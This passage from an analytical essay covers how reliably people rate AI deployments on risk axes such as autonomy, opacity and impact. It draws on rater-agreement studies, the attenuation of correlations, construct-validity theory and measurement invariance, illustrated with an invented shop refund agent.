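The evidence for descriptive level names is weaker. People rated autonomy more consistently with Framework C's "action", "decision" and "perception" than with Framework A's "high", "medium", "low" and "none". But Framework A also had longer definitions and an extra level, and CSET tested it in a different round with more systems. Framework B had short definitions like C's but kept vague names, and most of the improvement in autonomy ratings came between A and B. Aiken therefore attributes some of the improvement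 to the shorter definitions and the removal of "none". The OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems* claims only "some evidence" that descriptive names help. They probably do, because "action" describes what to look for, while a rater choosing "medium" has to compare the system with others they may never have seen.

#### When most people disagree with the experts

Caster is a program that predicts harmful interactions between drugs, and scientists then evaluate its predictions. Of the respondents who used Framework D, 76 per cent rated Caster's autonomy as medium. This easily passed the threshold for consistency, but the experts had rated it as low.

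Either the lay people or the experts may have misread the scale. Caster arguably fits the middle level of Framework C, because it produces a prediction for people to act on. The expert rating was also a consensus, usually among three to five people who did not always agree at first, which is why Aiken considers accuracy the weaker of the two measures.

The online respondents' lack of expertise is unlikely to fully explain CSET's results, because US government officials also had more trouble rating autonomy than impact. CSET gave Frameworks A, B and C to 11 officials, who matched the experts on 58 per cent of ratings, compared with 52 per cent for the online respondents. The officials rated impact consistently in 57 per cent of cases and autonomy in 29 per cent. These percentages are unstable, because only four to six officials rated each system.

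There seems to be no published replication. An OECD public consultation in June 2021 produced more than 160 further classifications, which were still being analysed when Aiken wrote. The systems of 2020 had little in common with today's agents, which can use many tools and switch between tasks. Raters may well find it harder to assign a single level of autonomy to such an agent than to an iceberg detector.

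### Later studies

Under the EU AI Act, a company's legal obligations depend on whether its system is prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or low-risk. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) had 78 practitioners at a large industrial company classify systems with a web tool that turns the Act's rules into questions. Each practitioner classified a single system from their own work. With no two independent ratings of the same system, we can't calculate a kappa to measure agreement. There were also no reference answers, so we can't tell how many of the 78 were right.

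The study is more useful as evidence of what people find difficult. Of the 67 practitioners who worked unobserved, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine of those mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside body to assess the system. Schnitzer and colleagues also watched 11 practitioners use the tool. Only half of the ten who answered a follow-up questionnaire felt confident using it without help.

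Other researchers have calculated agreement, but for tasks that only resemble placing a deployment on an axis. Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 published reports of AI incidents involving children. Two coders independently gave each incident a category of harm and one main failure, and flagged a plausible worst case when the report didn't confirm the harm. The team measured agreement on a random sample of 150. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers assigned each outage of an AI service to one of four causes, such as an infrastructure failure, and relabelled 31 outages as a check.

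In two other studies, people rated texts. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored how well reports about AI models covered social impact topics. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers read software developers' written answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI and placed each answer on a five-level scale.

*Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) used a language model to list the risks, mitigations and benefits of 138 uses of facial recognition. Three raters from a pool of eight then judged whether each list was correct and marked any items to remove.

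| Study | What people rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | harm category of an incident | α = 0.73 |
| | main failure behind it | α = 0.67 |
| | worst-case flag | κ = 0.58 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | cause of an outage | κ = 0.89 |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | coverage of social impacts, reports at release | α = 0.75 |
| | coverage of social impacts, later reports | α = 0.83 |
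| *You Shall Not Pass!* | level of autonomy a developer would accept | κ = 0.94 |
| Bogucka and colleagues | correctness of listed risks | ICC = 0.25 |
| | correctness of listed mitigations | ICC = 0.23 |
| | correctness of listed benefits | ICC = 0.47 |

The 0.94 is for levels of autonomy, the axis that CSET's respondents found so difficult. But the researchers were rating what a developer had written, usually in response to a question about roughly what the scale measures, whereas CSET's respondents had to work out a system's autonomy from a general-purpose description. So trained people can apply an autonomy scale consistently when they have the right information. We can't tell from this how consistently they would apply it to a working agent, with its many settings and permissions.

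The low figures for the *Atlas of AI Risks* also need careful interpretation. The raters judged only whether a risk was realistic, not how large it was. They judged 93 per cent of the risks, 95 per cent of the mitigations and 82 per cent of the benefits correct. When nearly every item is acceptable, the lists differ little in quality, and a few idiosyncratic rejections can make up most of the variation. Consistent with this, the ICC was highest for benefits, where the raters rejected the most. The low figures therefore suggest that one person's rejection of an item is weak evidence that something is wrong with it. They don't show that people can't agree about what the risks of facial recognition are.

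The incident codes lie between these extremes. In one incident from Jiao and colleagues, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team coded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms rather than a physical harm, since nobody was injured. They coded the main failure as the system's lack of reliability, but also noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Another careful coder could have chosen inadequate oversight as the main failure, and an analyst counting incidents would then have blamed the school's procedures instead of the detector.

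Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify an incident differently. Nobody has yet applied any of them to the full database, so there are no agreement figures for it as a whole.

### Why raters disagree, and what to do about it

We can't tell from a low kappa why raters disagree. They may understand the scale differently, know different things about the system, or care about different things, and fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

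#### Vague definitions

Suppose two of the shop's employees know everything about the refund agent, but one takes "the user" to mean the shop's staff and the other takes it to mean the customer. They will rate the agent differently on any scale defined by the user's role, and more information about the agent won't resolve the disagreement.

The AI Act has several terms of this kind. Schnitzer and colleagues found that practitioners struggled with "safety component", which helps to decide whether a system is high-risk. The Act defines the term differently from the EU's Machinery Regulation, so someone who knows the regulation may misclassify a system without noticing. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* that the Act sets no explicit boundary between limited and minimal risk, so they had to treat minimal risk as whatever was left over. The most common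 criticism in the CSET survey was also that the definitions were unclear.

Clearer wording, worked examples and trial runs are the right remedies here. The engineers who classified outages first had two people label about a fifth of the incidents, discussed the disagreements and rewrote their rulebook. This may partly explain their kappa of 0.89, although four technical causes are also easier to distinguish than eleven categories of harm. Similarly, the European Commission published draft guidelines in 2026 on high-risk systems under the AI Act, with examples from various sectors, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

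*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests settling the exact question before classifying incidents to count them. Its template specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to that risk, which event to count, and over what period. The shop could ask, "Of the customers whose refund requests the agent handles, how many have a valid request refused each month?" Two employees are more likely to agree on the answer than on whether the agent's failures are "serious".

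However, a precise definition can fail to describe what most people would call autonomy. If the shop defined high autonomy as a refund limit above 400 dollars, every employee would give the same answer. But an agent with a 300-dollar limit whose refunds nobody checks would then count as less autonomous than one with a 500-dollar limit whose every refund a manager reviews.

#### Missing information

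Raters who share a definition may still have to guess at the facts. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, had two human reviewers and six language models classify 15 trials from their public registry entries, answering true, false or uncertain for each category. Agreement was lowest on whether people oversee the AI's actions, where an average of 4.1 of the eight classifiers agreed. The team deliberately included difficult trials, so agreement would probably be higher for a typical trial.

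One trial used a computer program to tailor letters to parents who smoked, based on a test of their baby's nappies. The trial's registry entry didn't record whether a health professional read the letters before they were sent, so a reader couldn't tell from the entry how much oversight the program had, however well oversight was defined.

Missing evidence also explains many of the disagreements in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. The two assessors tended to differ when the documentation described a security control but no file they could inspect confirmed it. One person may give credit for a written promise that another would not count. Companies have had similar trouble classifying their products under the AI Act. In appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), which used drafts of the law, 18 per cent of the systems were high-risk, 42 per cent were low-risk and 40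 per cent were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* lists a lack of information about some systems as one cause of unclear results.

The remedy is to get the facts, which the shop could do by showing both employees the agent's refund limit, its permissions and a month of its logs. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* examines the code for features that relate to the agent's impact and to human oversight. Where the facts aren't available, raters should be able to say so. Sidhu and colleagues describe a taxonomy in the AI Incident Database that allows this by having annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". If raters had to choose a level, readers couldn't tell whether the raters understood the system and disagreed about it or whether nobody outside the supplier could assess it.

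Opacity is a special case. If two employees disagree about why the refund agent rejected a request, and they disagree because neither can find out, their disagreement is itself some evidence that the agent is opaque.

#### Different values

Now suppose the employees agree on the definitions and have read the same logs. The agent refuses a valid request for a $60 refund once a week on average. The employees rate its impact differently, though neither is mistaken about the agent. One rates it as low because the sums are small and the customers can appeal, while the other rates it as medium because some customers need the money and many won't appeal.

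In a possible example from the CSET experiment, 64 per cent of respondents said that the face-image tool posed a risk to fundamental human rights, although they were told only that developers used its scores to judge how reliable an image was. Aiken suggests that public debate about facial recognition influenced them. Some may have misread what the tool does. Others may have understood it and thought that anything that improves facial recognition threatens people's rights. A better description would correct only the first group.

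An agency can respond to such a disagreement by splitting the axis. Its staff can estimate how many people lose how much, which is a factual question, and somebody with the authority to do so can decide how much loss counts as "high". The agency can also publish the spread of ratings and the reasons for them. Training raters until they agree would be a poor response, because it replaces some people's values with those of whoever wrote the training material.

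#### Separating the causes

The shop could find out which problem it has by changing one thing at a time. It could give the employees more information and see whether their ratings converge, then clarify the definitions and compare the ratings again. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to come from values, though it may also come from carelessness. CSET varied the rubric and the frameworks but not how much respondents knew about a given system, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement about autonomy came from the definitions and how much from the short descriptions.

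Averaging several ratings helps with carelessness and other random errors. If a single rating has a reliability of r, the mean of k ratings has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

provided that the raters' errors are independent. With r = 0.25, for example, nine raters give a mean with a reliability of 0.75. But averaging does nothing about a misunderstanding that all the raters share, and it turns a dispute between people who say "low" and people who say "high" into a "medium" that none of them believes.

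### How noise can make one property look like two

Unreliable ratings also affect the number of dimensions that a framework seems to have. If someone scores the same deployments on two axes to see whether they measure the same property, random error lowers the correlation between the scores, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first axis × reliability of second axis)

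Suppose that "decision authority" in one framework and "independence from intervention" in another are nearly the same property, with a true correlation of 0.9. If raters score the first with a reliability of 0.5 and the second with a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be

0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49

Two axes with a correlation of 0.9 share 81 per cent of their variance, while at 0.49 they share only 24 per cent. Someone who saw only the observed correlation of 0.49 would probably conclude that the frameworks measure two related but distinct properties, and might ask companies to report both. But even if the two names referred to exactly the same property, the observed correlation would be only about 0.55.

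An analyst who knows the reliabilities can undo the effect by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of their product. But if the analyst mistakenly believed that both reliabilities were 0.8, the corrected correlation would be about 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the axes would still look distinct. An ICC is a suitable measure of reliability here, and a kappa with quadratic weights usually comes close to it, but a percentage of agreement is not suitable.

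The formula also assumes that errors on the two axes are unrelated, which is doubtful if the same person scores both. An employee who distrusts AI may rate every agent too high on both autonomy and impact, and one who likes it may rate every agent too low on both. These errors would raise the correlation between the axes and could make two properties look like one. It is better to have different people score each axis, and several people score each deployment.

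CSET's figures aren't in a form that allows this correction, and the other studies rated different things. If a survey of agents found a correlation of 0.5 between two risk axes, we couldn't tell whether the axes were two properties or one property measured badly.

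## What evidence would show that an axis measures what its name says?

Raters who agree on the refund agent's autonomy score could still be measuring how sophisticated the agent looks or how much they trust its supplier. Since the 1950s, psychologists have developed standards for the further evidence needed to show that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

### A network of predictions

The simplest way to check a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an outcome people already accept as what they want to know. For example, an employer can give job applicants a test with wooden blocks and later compare their scores with the quality of their work. Nobody has such a criterion for anxiety, or for the autonomy of an AI system. For these cases, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that researchers first state how the construct should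 relate to observable facts and to other constructs, and then check whether the scores fit. Cronbach and Meehl call this system of relations a nomological network. The relations can be exact laws or only statistical tendencies.

Their example is an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. It correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its negligible correlations with social class and career aims matter just as much, because they make it fairly safe to reject the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

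A network for autonomy might predict that more autonomous agents ask staff fewer questions per case and complete more of their usual work at night, when the staff have gone home. It might also predict that autonomy scores have little relation to the underlying model's skill at arithmetic. These are guesses, but each could turn out to be false, which is what Cronbach and Meehl require. They criticize test designers who offer a plausible story in place of results: "Rationalization is not construct validation." The seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected are a reasonable starting point for a network, but they contain few predictions that could fail.

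Two people can validate a measure together only if they accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assaults and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that the test doesn't. Similarly, logs showing that the calculator agent ran for a month without staff would support its level 5 rating on the user-role scale, but they wouldn't persuade someone who thinks an agent with a single automated task has little autonomy.

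A construct may be measurable even if the first measure of it is poor. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury columns agreed with touch only roughly, but different observers got similar readings from them, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The thermometer then replaced touch as the standard, and physicists later explained why it works. Expert ratings of autonomy could be a similar starting point. If a measure taken from an agent's logs agreed with the ratings moderately well and gave more consistent results, researchers could reasonably trust it over the ratings. So the disagreement that CSET found among its raters doesn't show that autonomy is unmeasurable.

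Cronbach and Meehl also show how to set limits on the share of variation in a score that reflects the construct. Suppose we define autonomy as independent of capability, but autonomy scores correlate at 0.40 with a capability test. Then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the scores (0.40²) has nothing to do with autonomy as we defined it. This inference depends on the definition being right. Companies probably give more capable models more freedom. If so, autonomy and capability are correlated among deployments, and part of the 0.40 reflects that relationship rather than a flaw in the scores.

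### Separating the axis from the method

A score depends partly on the procedure used to produce it. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike reported that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. He thought this was far too high to reflect the teachers themselves, and concluded that the raters' general impression of a person had influenced both ratings. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call variation that comes from the procedure "method variance". To detect it, they recommend measuring at least two properties with at least two methods and correlating all the measures with each other. Different measures of one property should correlate well (convergent validity), and better than measures of different properties do (discriminant validity).

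Here is how this would work for autonomy and opacity. Imagine that researchers score 200 deployments on both axes by three methods. Experts read a description of each deployment and choose levels. Analysts inspect its code and permissions. A third team examines its logs, counting the cases that the agent closed without staff (for autonomy) and the decisions whose reasons an employee couldn't reconstruct (for opacity). All the numbers in this table are invented:

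| | Autonomy, experts | Opacity, experts | Autonomy, code | Opacity, code | Autonomy, logs | Opacity, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, experts | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Opacity, experts | 0.65 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Autonomy, code | **0.35** | 0.20 | (0.80) | | | |
| Opacity, code | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.65 | (0.80) | | |
| Autonomy, logs | **0.35** | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Opacity, logs | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.65 | (0.80) |

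The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and those in bold are correlations between different measures of the same axis. Campbell and Fiske would check four things:

- The bold correlations should be clearly above zero. With 200 deployments, 0.35 is.
- They should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither axis nor method. They do, since 0.35 is more than 0.20.
- They should also exceed the correlations between different axes measured by the same method. They don't, since 0.35 is well below 0.65.
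- The axes should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method we use. Two axes have only one correlation between them, so checking this properly would take at least three.

We can go further if we assume that each score is the sum of an axis part, a method part and random error, that a method affects both axes equally, and that the biases of different methods are unrelated. Let *a* be the share of the variation that comes from the axis, *m* the share from the method, and *r* the true correlation between autonomy and opacity. Then

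same axis, different methods: a = 0.35

different axes, different methods: a × r = 0.20, so r ≈ 0.57

different axes, same method: a × r + m = 0.65, so m = 0.45

The remaining 20 per cent is random error. The autonomy score an expert gives an agent therefore depends more on how the experts rate things than on how autonomous the agent is.

Someone who had only the expert ratings could not notice this. They would see reliable scores and a correlation of 0.65 between the axes. Correcting for attenuation would raise it to 0.81, because the correction removes random error but leaves the method variance in. They would probably decide that autonomy and opacity are nearly one property, when the true correlation is 0.57. The table still gives evidence that autonomy is real, because something specific to it shows up in all three methods. But no single method is good enough to place a particular deployment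 on the axis. Averaging a deployment's autonomy scores from all three would raise the axis's share of the variation from 35 to about 62 per cent.

Real tables can look much worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934 on the courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The classmates mostly seem to have recorded how much they liked each other, or something equally general.

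A test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence, whose parts correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. These parts often correlated more highly with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think social intelligence was a separate dimension. A new risk axis could fail in the same way if its scores correlated too highly with those of an older axis.

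#### What counts as a method?

A correlation of 0.35 between code and logs could also mean that permitted autonomy, which is set by an agent's code and permissions, and exercised autonomy, which is recorded in its logs, are two different properties rather than one being a faulty measure of the other. If no customer ever asks for more than 60 dollars, agents with limits of 100 and 500 dollars will leave identical logs.

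Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that researchers too often treat the method side of such a table as noise. Their own example uses data from 18,047 people on traits such as self-concept and enjoyment, with school subjects (mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology) in place of methods. They also object to Campbell and Fiske's practice of drawing conclusions from raw correlations, because random error distorts them. They estimate each combination of trait and subject from several indicators, then statistically test the differences between the resulting correlations. Doing the same for AI deployments would require several indicators of autonomy from the code and several more from the logs.

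#### Reading autonomy from code

Code inspection already exists as a possible second method for autonomy. For *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents. They looked for particular settings in the code. One setting, for example, determines whether an agent waits for human input after every step, only when it is about to stop, or never. An expert reading a product description works from quite different evidence, so the two methods should have few errors in common. The researchers scored five attributes on three levels each, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

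| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | conversation only | can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | restricted internet, memory and computing power | open access to the internet and the host machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | fixed sequence of interactions | no limit on interactions | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | always consults the user | never consults the user | 0.65 |
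| Observability | dashboards or explanations for users | no logs | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which is encouraging for a first attempt. Actions were hard to score because developers can add their own tools, which the standard settings don't show. The low kappa may also be partly due to the sample, since eight of the ten applications were rated at the highest level.

To use this scheme in a table like the invented one, a researcher would have to leave observability out of the autonomy score. The scheme counts observability as part of autonomy, but whether an application keeps logs is also an obvious indicator of opacity. If the same fact entered both scores, the axes would correlate by construction. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* also leaves to future work a comparison of the scores with how these applications behave when they run.

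### From the score to its use

In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take on it. This is broader than whether the score measures a property, and it means a score can be valid for one purpose but not another. For example, an autonomy level might be good enough for choosing which agents to inspect first but not for deciding who pays for a wrongful refund.

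Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this into a procedure. He asks test users to write out each inference between the observation and the decision, and then to look for evidence on the weakest ones. For the refund agent, the chain might be:

1. The employee's answers about the agent put it at level 4.
2. Another employee, or the same one next month, would reach the same level.
3. The level describes the agent at work in this shop, and not only the supplier's demonstration.
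4. The shop should audit agents at level 4 every week.

Studies of agreement provide evidence about step 2 but not about later steps. A rating that relies on the AWS product page fails at step 3. Step 4 requires evidence about what goes wrong at level 4 and whether weekly audits catch it.

This broad view has become the official one in the United States. It underlies the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish together. According to Sireci and Padilla, the *Standards* build an argument for a test from five sources of evidence: its content, the response processes of those who use it, its internal structure, its relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. The latest edition dates from 2014, and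 AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the committee revising it. NCME's *President's Message* (2026) reported in June that the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn.

### Does the property have to exist?

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, correlations and useful decisions can be evidence of validity, but they aren't part of its definition.

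The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about an autonomy scale. Suppose the shop calculates its autonomy level by adding points for the refund limit, the share of cases closed without staff, and whether the agent starts cases unprompted. Raters agree on the levels, agents with high levels make more wrongful refunds, and weekly audits of those agents catch most of the mistakes. Under the *Standards*, the shop has a strong case for using the level to schedule audits. Under the definition of Borsboom and colleagues, the level is probably not a valid measure of autonomy, because the three features need not reflect a single underlying attribute.

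An axis can also meet Borsboom and colleagues' standard for validity but fail Messick's. Suppose the user-role levels track a real property, how far a developer designed the agent to operate without its user, and changing the design changes the level. The levels would then be valid by Borsboom and colleagues' standard. But a shop that used them to rank its agents by danger would watch the calculator agent more closely than the refund agent. A follower of Messick would call the levels invalid for that use. Borsboom and colleagues could reply that the measurement was fine and the shop had made a bad decision with it.

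The causal definition has the advantage of suggesting an experiment. The shop could start requiring a manager's approval for every refund, which surely lowers the agent's autonomy. If the score stays the same, as it would for a rating based on the product page, then it doesn't measure the autonomy of this deployment, however well it correlates with other things. Cronbach and Meehl also valued experiments in which researchers change the property themselves and check whether the test score changes. Narrow axes meet the definition more easily than broad ones. How often the agent waits for approval is plainly a real property, and changing it changes the count in the logs. It is much less clear what would have to exist for "autonomy" to satisfy the definition.

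Shepard (2016), in *Validity Reprise and Progress*, defends the broad definition partly on practical grounds. Testing specialists have taught policymakers, citizens and courts to use the word "validity" in high-stakes cases, and she thinks it is too late to give it a narrower technical meaning. Similarly, a regulator who hears that an autonomy scale is valid will probably assume it is fit for use in regulation. Shepard adds that the *Standards* call for both theory and evidence that a test works as intended, so a score isn't valid merely because people find it useful.

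Whether risk axes correspond to structure in AI systems is close to the question Borsboom and colleagues ask, but most people who use the axes need an answer to Messick's question. A framework's designers could avoid a lot of confusion by stating which of the two questions they claim to answer.

### Does a level mean the same for a chatbot and a trading agent?

A scale can work well among chatbots and also among trading agents, yet mislead anyone who compares the two. Measurement invariance is the property that prevents this: deployments with the same amount of autonomy get the same expected score, whatever kind of deployment they are. In the notation for latent variables, with a constant added, a score for a deployment of type *g* is

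X = τ_g + λ_g η + ε

where η is the deployment's autonomy, λ_g is how strongly autonomy affects the score, τ_g is the score that a deployment with no autonomy would get, and ε is random error. The scale is invariant, as far as average scores go, if τ and λ are the same for every type.

Suppose autonomy, η, runs from 0 to 10, and raters are warier of systems that handle money. They give chatbots an average level of 1 + 0.4η and trading agents an average level of 2 + 0.4η. A chatbot and a trading agent that both have an autonomy of 5 then get levels 3 and 4. Rankings within each type are still correct, and raters may agree perfectly, so neither a reliability check nor a correlation calculated among chatbots alone would reveal the bias. A rule that requires extra controls at level 4 would apply to the trading agent but not to the equally autonomous chatbot.

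The strength λ can vary too. In ten minutes without a human check, a chatbot might send a few dozen replies while a trading agent places thousands of orders, so an extra unchecked minute may indicate a larger increase in autonomy for one than for the other. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* compares an agent that asks for approval only after trying several search tools with one that asks after every mouse click. It isn't obvious which is more autonomous, and the paper suggests that the answer may depend on the kind of action that needs approval. A trading agent that chooses its own strategy but asks before each order could be at the same level as a chatbot that asks before each reply.

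Trading agents may really be more autonomous than chatbots, so researchers can't tell from a gap in average levels whether the scale is at fault. To test the scale, they need several indicators. They could find chatbots and trading agents that match on all the indicators but one, and see whether the remaining indicator still differs by type. They could also fit the equation to both types with τ and λ forced to be equal across types, and check whether it fits much worse than when τ and λ can differ. None of the frameworks reports such a test for its axes.

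The evidence need not be the same for both types. Cronbach and Meehl note that physicists can't use the same instrument on the sun and on a gas in a room, but they speak of the temperature of both because a theory connects the readings. Nobody has a comparable theory for converting a measure of unsupervised orders into one of unsupervised replies, so for now it is safer to compare chatbots only with other chatbots.

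### What the AI risk frameworks can offer

Framework designers have put most of their effort into content, the first kind of evidence in the *Standards*. They have consulted definitions, documents, demonstrator projects and expert groups to find out what a framework should cover. This is sensible, but content evidence is strongest when everyone agrees on the full domain and the designers sample from it systematically, as a spelling test can sample from a dictionary, and there is no agreed domain for autonomy.

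#### The three-manager panel

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) is unusual in making an explicit case for construct validity. Its framework classifies engineering teams, rather than deployments, on seven dimensions with three values each. The dimensions include action autonomy, risk ownership, and how fast the system changes. Iyer supports the framework with published catalogues of AI threats, an existing technical benchmark, and a panel of three senior engineering managers with a median of 15 years in management.

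Iyer asked the managers whether they recognised each dimension in their own teams, could tell the three main types of team apart, and had seen each type of failure or found it plausible. They recognised the dimensions in 15 of 17 ratings and the failures in 57 of 59. All three managers gave exactly the same answer on 11 of 33 items. Iyer reports no chance-corrected coefficient, arguing that it would be uninformative when nearly every answer is positive.

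Iyer cautions that the panel is too small to give more than supporting evidence, and that it shows practitioners recognise the framework but not how teams behave. Iyer proposes following it with a panel of about five to ten managers from more fields and a separate study of behaviour.

Even a much larger panel would leave the main question open, because a manager can recognise two dimensions that are really one. Iyer concedes that unclear ownership often goes together with poor triggers for escalating a problem, but keeps both dimensions because a team could have one weakness without the other. That is a good conceptual argument, but Campbell and Fiske would ask how strongly scores on the two dimensions correlate.

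The panel was also unlikely to count against the framework. One member did not recognise two of the dimensions, action autonomy and the range of data an agent can reach, but that member's team keeps a human in the loop. Iyer considers this consistent with the framework, since people recognise autonomy once they have worked with it. This may be right, but recognition would also have counted as support. The technical benchmark is not fully independent evidence either, because Iyer is one of its two authors. The most informative result may be that experts whom Iyer consulted early on kept raising the control of costs and of the growing number of AI tools, which none of the seven dimensions covers. Iyer reports this and suggests an eighth dimension.

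#### The other four kinds of evidence

Evidence on response processes concerns what people do when they assign a score. Cronbach and Meehl mention a US Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Schnitzer and colleagues collected such evidence by watching practitioners classify systems under the AI Act. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* reports difficulty distinguishing logs that help a developer fix bugs from information that lets a user see what the agent is doing. Two raters could therefore score different things, record-keeping if they count any log and oversight if they consider what the user can see.

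Evidence about internal structure would show whether the indicators of an axis correlate with each other. We can check this roughly for the ten AutoGen applications by coding the three levels as 0, 1 and 2. Actions and environment correlate at 0.83, but observability correlates negatively with each of the other four attributes, from −0.14 with orchestration to −0.50 with actions, so applications whose agents could do more tended to be easier to monitor. Ten applications are far too few to establish this, and the result for actions depends on only two that scored below the top level. If the pattern held up in a larger sample, observability could still be part of a total, but it would be a poor indicator of a latent variable that also drives the other four.

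Campbell and Fiske's method provides evidence from an axis's relations to other variables, and the frameworks offer almost no evidence of this kind. Researchers have started to apply the method to AI models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that benchmarks that share a format sometimes correlate more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

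Evidence about consequences would show what happens once people act on the scores. In Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching, a test may well be valid if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, but the test has a problem if only the score improves. Similarly, a supplier could lower an agent's autonomy level by adding an approval button. The agent becomes less autonomous if staff read each case before they press the button, but if they press it two hundred times a day without looking, only the score has changed. INSYTE's evaluators mostly thought that the framework could be useful, but that was a prediction, not evidence of what happened when people used it.

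### Should AI evaluation adopt these standards?

Jacobs and Wallach made an early case for doing so in their work on fairness, formally published in 2021. According to Desai et al., Wallach et al., Salaudeen et al. and Bean et al. then argued in 2025 papers for using convergent and discriminant validity to design or examine AI benchmarks. Kearns (2025) explains the appeal in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Policymakers care more about whether a model can do mathematics than about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark, because the ability determines whether people can trust it with tax returns or lessons. Every benchmark has flaws, but several together can estimate the ability better than any one of them.

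Psychologists often ignore these standards themselves. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, writes that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test a measure against a nomological network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. He concludes that psychologists should test their measures more rigorously. An AI risk framework can likewise mention construct validity without having established it.

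A more technical difficulty is the lack of a trusted measure to start from. A psychologist with a new anxiety test can compare it with an established one. Desai and colleagues point out that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated this way, and that benchmark designers often leave the concepts they mean to measure vague. A low correlation between two measures may then mean that one or both are bad, or that they define the concept differently. Desai and colleagues therefore compare whole groups of benchmarks instead of treating any one as the standard. Framework designers could do the same with autonomy scales, but they would first have to score the same deployments on each scale.

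AI systems also differ from the people for whom psychologists built these methods. Kearns warns that when researchers apply standard factor models to language models, the "abilities" they extract are often proxies for model size. Deployments pose a similar problem because suppliers sell features together, so five hundred shops that use the AWS agent with its default settings are closer to one observation than to five hundred. A convincing study would need to include deployments from many suppliers and, where possible, vary the settings deliberately.

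Some frameworks may not need construct validation. Cronbach and Meehl call for it when nobody accepts a criterion or a defined body of content as fully adequate. If a shop defines "level 4" as "issues refunds without approval" and means nothing more by it, the shop only has to check that its agent does this. Anyone who uses the level to predict how the agent will act in a new situation, or to compare the agent with one that writes software, needs more evidence.

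## Are autonomy, opacity and affordances single dimensions, bundles or totals?

Campbell and Fiske's method of comparing several measures of one property makes sense only if those measures should agree. They should if an axis is a single dimension, meaning one property that affects them all, but they need not if it is a bundle (several properties that share a name) or a total that somebody calculates from such properties. Autonomy and opacity look like bundles. Affordances are a list of tools and permissions, which becomes an axis only when somebody decides how much each item counts.

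### Reflective and formative measures

In a reflective measure, the construct causes its indicators, each with a strength λᵢ called its loading (Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ). In a formative measure, the indicators make up the construct:

η = γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + … + ζ

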